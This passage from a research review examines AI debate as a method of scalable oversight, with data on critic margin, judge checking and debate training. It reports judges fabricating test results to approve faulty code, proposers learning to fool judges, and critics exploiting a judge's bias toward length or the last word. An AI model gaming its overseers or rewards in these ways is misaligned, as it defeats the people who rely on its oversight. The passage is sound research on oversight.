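| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 11 | 1 | +2.3 |

The margin matches the gains well, but the size of the self-gap also separates the pairs that benefited from those that didn't. The three pairs that benefited had the three largest self-gaps, and any cut-off between 12 and 16 points would have sorted all five pairs correctly. Elasky and colleagues are right that a positive self-gap is not enough, but their data do not rule out that a large one predicts success.

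Five pairs are too few to settle which predictor is better. A measurement unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs highest one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose three pairs out of five. The margin does have the advantage of a natural cut-off at zero, whereas nobody could have known beforehand that a self-gap of 12 points would be too small and 16 large enough.

Margin and gain also match partly because both subtract the judge's unaided score, so a judge that happens to do badly alone will seem to have a large margin and a large gain. If the judge copied the critic's verdicts, the two columns would be identical.

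### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

The second condition Elasky and colleagues propose is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. To measure this, they had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge did its own work, such as tracing a program or constructing a counterexample. The table shows how often judges did so when they reached a correct verdict.

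| Judge | Sees only the answer | Also sees the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% |

The three judges that benefited from debate kept checking, while the other two largely stopped once a critic had spoken. No human confirmed these labels, and each figure rests on fewer than 100 transcripts, but a fall from 67% to 16% is too large to be explained by sampling error.

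One programming problem asked for a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The proposed program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B went through the sample inputs and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a total of at least 2n − 1. Qwen3.5-35B derived this bound itself, tried a three-node case with a total below 5, and found that the program failed.

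In another debate, the critic correctly told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge responded with a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

These cases fit the proposed explanation, but the overall scores give some reason to doubt it. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within about three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic. A judge that could reliably check objections should do better than its critic, because it would keep the real flaws and throw out the invented ones. But gpt-oss-20B, which checked least, can't have been copying its critic consistently, because that would have lowered its score from 0.79 to about 0.73, and it stayed between 0.77 and 0.79.

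The margin's success as a predictor hints that judges are copying the critic's verdict. Two equally accurate readers can notice different errors, so a critic with a margin of zero could still help a judge that checks its reasons. If only critics with a positive margin help, judges may be relying on the critic's verdict more than on its argument.

In their post, Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' recall (roughly, how often a judge's verdict was right) both when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

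| Strong model and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

They conclude that judges are "likely just rubber stamping", which is stronger than the table supports. A judge that always followed the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, but these judges resisted a wrong critic about half the time. The questions that critics get wrong are also probably harder, so some of the drop between columns would have happened without any critic. A cleaner test would show one judge the same answer twice, once with a true critique and once with a false one.

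The critic and the judge also always came from the same model family, though sometimes from slightly different generations. They may share mistakes, which would make the judge unusually likely to accept the critic's errors.

Some evidence suggests that the margin alone does not predict whether debate helps. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started out almost equally accurate and read debates by the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so its advantage over each must have been about the same. Yet debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. If the drop was not due to chance, the results differed because of how the two judges used what they read.

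### Better prompts and better judges

Elasky and colleagues re-ran the first pair's judging with a simpler prompt and with a stronger judge, without changing the debates. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge | Prompt | Sees only the answer | After debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.66 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.75 | 0.85 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.80 | 0.84 | +3.3 |
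| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.79 | 0.84 | +1.9 |

The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and to trace the code itself, which sometimes led to errors. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of an imagined bug that a line of the program ruled out. The unaided judge did much better with the simpler prompt, so about half of the original gain from debate came from a prompt that lowered the baseline.

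The score after debate stayed near 0.84 with every judge and prompt, close to the critic's own 0.86. This supports the idea that the critic's ability sets the level a judge can reach and that the gain depends on how far below that level the judge starts. In the last two rows, the critic and judge are the same model, but the critic still marks answers better, so part of the margin can come from prompts.

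A simpler prompt can lower a model's scores. It did so for gpt-oss-20B in every format, partly because the model gave more verdicts in a form the researchers' software could not read.

The two conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It includes no judge that checks carefully but has a weak critic, or that has a strong critic but doesn't check. Either condition alone might explain the results, or both might only reflect that the successful pairs contain the more capable models.

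### Does anyone need to reply?

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. If the goal is only to label each answer, asking a strong model to check the answer once and showing its comments to the judge would work about as well as a full debate and use less compute.

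This finding is about models not trained to debate. The critic had read the answer before its first statement, so the later rounds mostly repeated a disagreement the judge had already seen. Replies should be more useful when the critic has learned to make false objections, and in the training experiments below they sometimes are.

### Maths, and the choice of baseline

Elasky and colleagues left maths out of their original paper because critics in pilot debates sometimes accepted an unproved step in a solution whose final number was right. Scoring by the final number counted these debates as successes. The June 2026 version of their post adds three sets of hard maths problems anyway, with the following macro-F1 scores.

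| Strong model and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

They count the first two pairs as successes because debate beats consultancy. But consultancy made all three judges worse than they were with no speeches, because confident defences of wrong answers misled them. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate helped the judge in the first pair, made no difference to gpt-oss, and made the judge in the third pair slightly worse. This is the comparison that matters in practice, because a developer can always show the judge only the answer.

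The commenter who called the method a scaffolded grader also suspected that macro-F1 favours debate, because it can penalise judges that mostly agree with the proposer, as they do after consultancy. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated the gains in balanced accuracy and found 13–14 points for the three original successes and about 6 for the two in maths, so the improvement over consultancy is not an artefact of macro-F1.

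An earlier February 2026 post by Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. With smaller models, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one programming experiment, two models each proposed a solution and then argued. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after these debates, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. Apparently the judge assumed that one of the two confident debaters must be right.

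The later paper attributes this to faulty tests. A review of all 1,140 problems in the original benchmark found defects in 57% of them, and critics can exploit a bad test by truthfully saying that a good program will fail it. Faulty tests may explain the 90%, but they don't explain why a format with one proposer and one critic still scored below consultancy (72.6% compared with 78.0%) on ARC-AGI puzzles, which have no such tests. Debate overtook consultancy there only when the researchers generated four versions of each speech and used the best.

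### When the debaters simply know more

Earlier experiments often gave debaters information that the judge did not have. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a simple classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters.

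The classifier could read the pixels but could not identify which ones mattered, so the debaters helped by selecting evidence. They did not need to reason better than the judge about evidence available to both them and the judge.

Most later work used the same idea with text. The debaters read a long story, and the judge answered a question about it from the quotations the debaters chose to show. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models write several arguments and kept the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones.

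Consultancy showed the opposite trend. Julian Michael points out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this comparison was partly unfair, since the AI judge believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge whose confidence more closely matched how often it was right, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They also trained the debaters, and judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved. Consultancy training brought no such gain.

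These experiments guarantee a large critic's margin, because a judge that has not read the story can do little better than guess, and a quotation is easy to check. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on maths, code and logic, where the judge sees everything, and found smaller gains over consultancy there.

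Hidden information is somewhat realistic, since an AI system that has spent a week on a research project will have seen many things its supervisor has not. But a supervisor who could read all of it and still not understand it needs a different kind of help, and the experiments with hidden stories provide little evidence about that kind.

### How the difference in ability matters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to predict success from general ability instead of the critic's margin. It gives each model separate ratings for supervising and for defeating supervision. As in chess, a player rated 400 points below its opponent should win one game in eleven:

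chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)).

It then compares these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking. In debates about TruthfulQA questions, more able models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge as debaters. Results were similar on two other question sets, and on a fourth both ratings stayed mostly the same as ability increased. In the game of hiding flaws in code, attacking ratings rose more with general ability than guarding ratings did.

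A flat rating for debaters is encouraging, and it makes sense because a more able liar also faces a more able opponent. This is why debate's estimated success rate, given earlier as 51.7%, is far above those of the other games. But that lead is hard to interpret because the games have different chance levels, and a judge that picks one of debate's two sides at random succeeds half the time.

General ability is a rougher guide than the margin because it isn't specific to the task. It doesn't show whether a judge already marks answers as well as its critic does.

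### Arguing against one's own belief

Debate's core assumption is about lying, but most experiments assign debaters a right or wrong answer to defend. A model that defends a wrong answer it believes is not lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues tried to test lying more directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

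Models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. This gives the assumption some support, but shared opinions could also explain it. The judge is a language model too, so a debater that argues for its own view may often be arguing for what the judge already thinks. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that truth has an advantage.

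When the researchers described a judge whose views opposed the models' and let the models choose a side, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. GPT-5 also compared pairs of arguments by the same model and rated those that went against the model's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

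### Debaters trained to win

Elasky and colleagues ran all of their debates on existing models without further training. Training a critic for debate rewards it for changing the judge's verdict, which could raise its margin or teach it to mislead.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the answerer and the critic, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The tasks were competition-style maths problems. On these tasks, the critic won whenever the judge rejected the answer. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% when the model trained against the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

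Debate kept the judge checking carefully for longer, which is the more useful result. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and accuracy fell after its peak. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge kept working through solutions step by step, and accuracy did not fall in the same way. At least in this case, an opponent made the judge check more, the opposite of what happened with gpt-oss-20B.

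The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will lead players to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to debate competition maths with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In debates with a second critique, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked in the last speech, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising and ended above that of a model trained by consultancy.

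This makes sense because the method compares each reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer still earns more than a wrong one on average, so the proposer learns to prefer it. Learning depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, as in the earlier example of the gullible judge. A smaller difference makes learning slower and noisier, and if there is no difference, the proposer learns nothing useful.

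Wells and colleagues also tried Qwen3-30B itself as the judge. It could mark the answers almost perfectly before training began, and debate had no visible advantage over consultancy in this setup. The critic's margin would predict this, since the critic had almost nothing to add. The results come from a single training run of each kind, so they are suggestive at best.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that do best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this drop. Selecting the most effective critiques had no measurable benefit. Replies from the proposer helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

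That leaves a disagreement about whether the critic needs training. In the Google DeepMind experiments, critics that did not train alongside the proposer brought no benefit. Arcadia Alignment's main tests used only 28 questions and fairly little selection, so they could easily have missed an effect that appears once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained critic.

Training can also fail in protocols with better theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover-estimator games, debates in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. The agents settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information.

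A further experiment by Google DeepMind separates the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues could not separate. The researchers froze the proposer's solutions and trained critics using the true answers. One critic learned to label solutions right or wrong accurately. Another, rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Even when the critic's margin is large, debate may therefore help little if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments.
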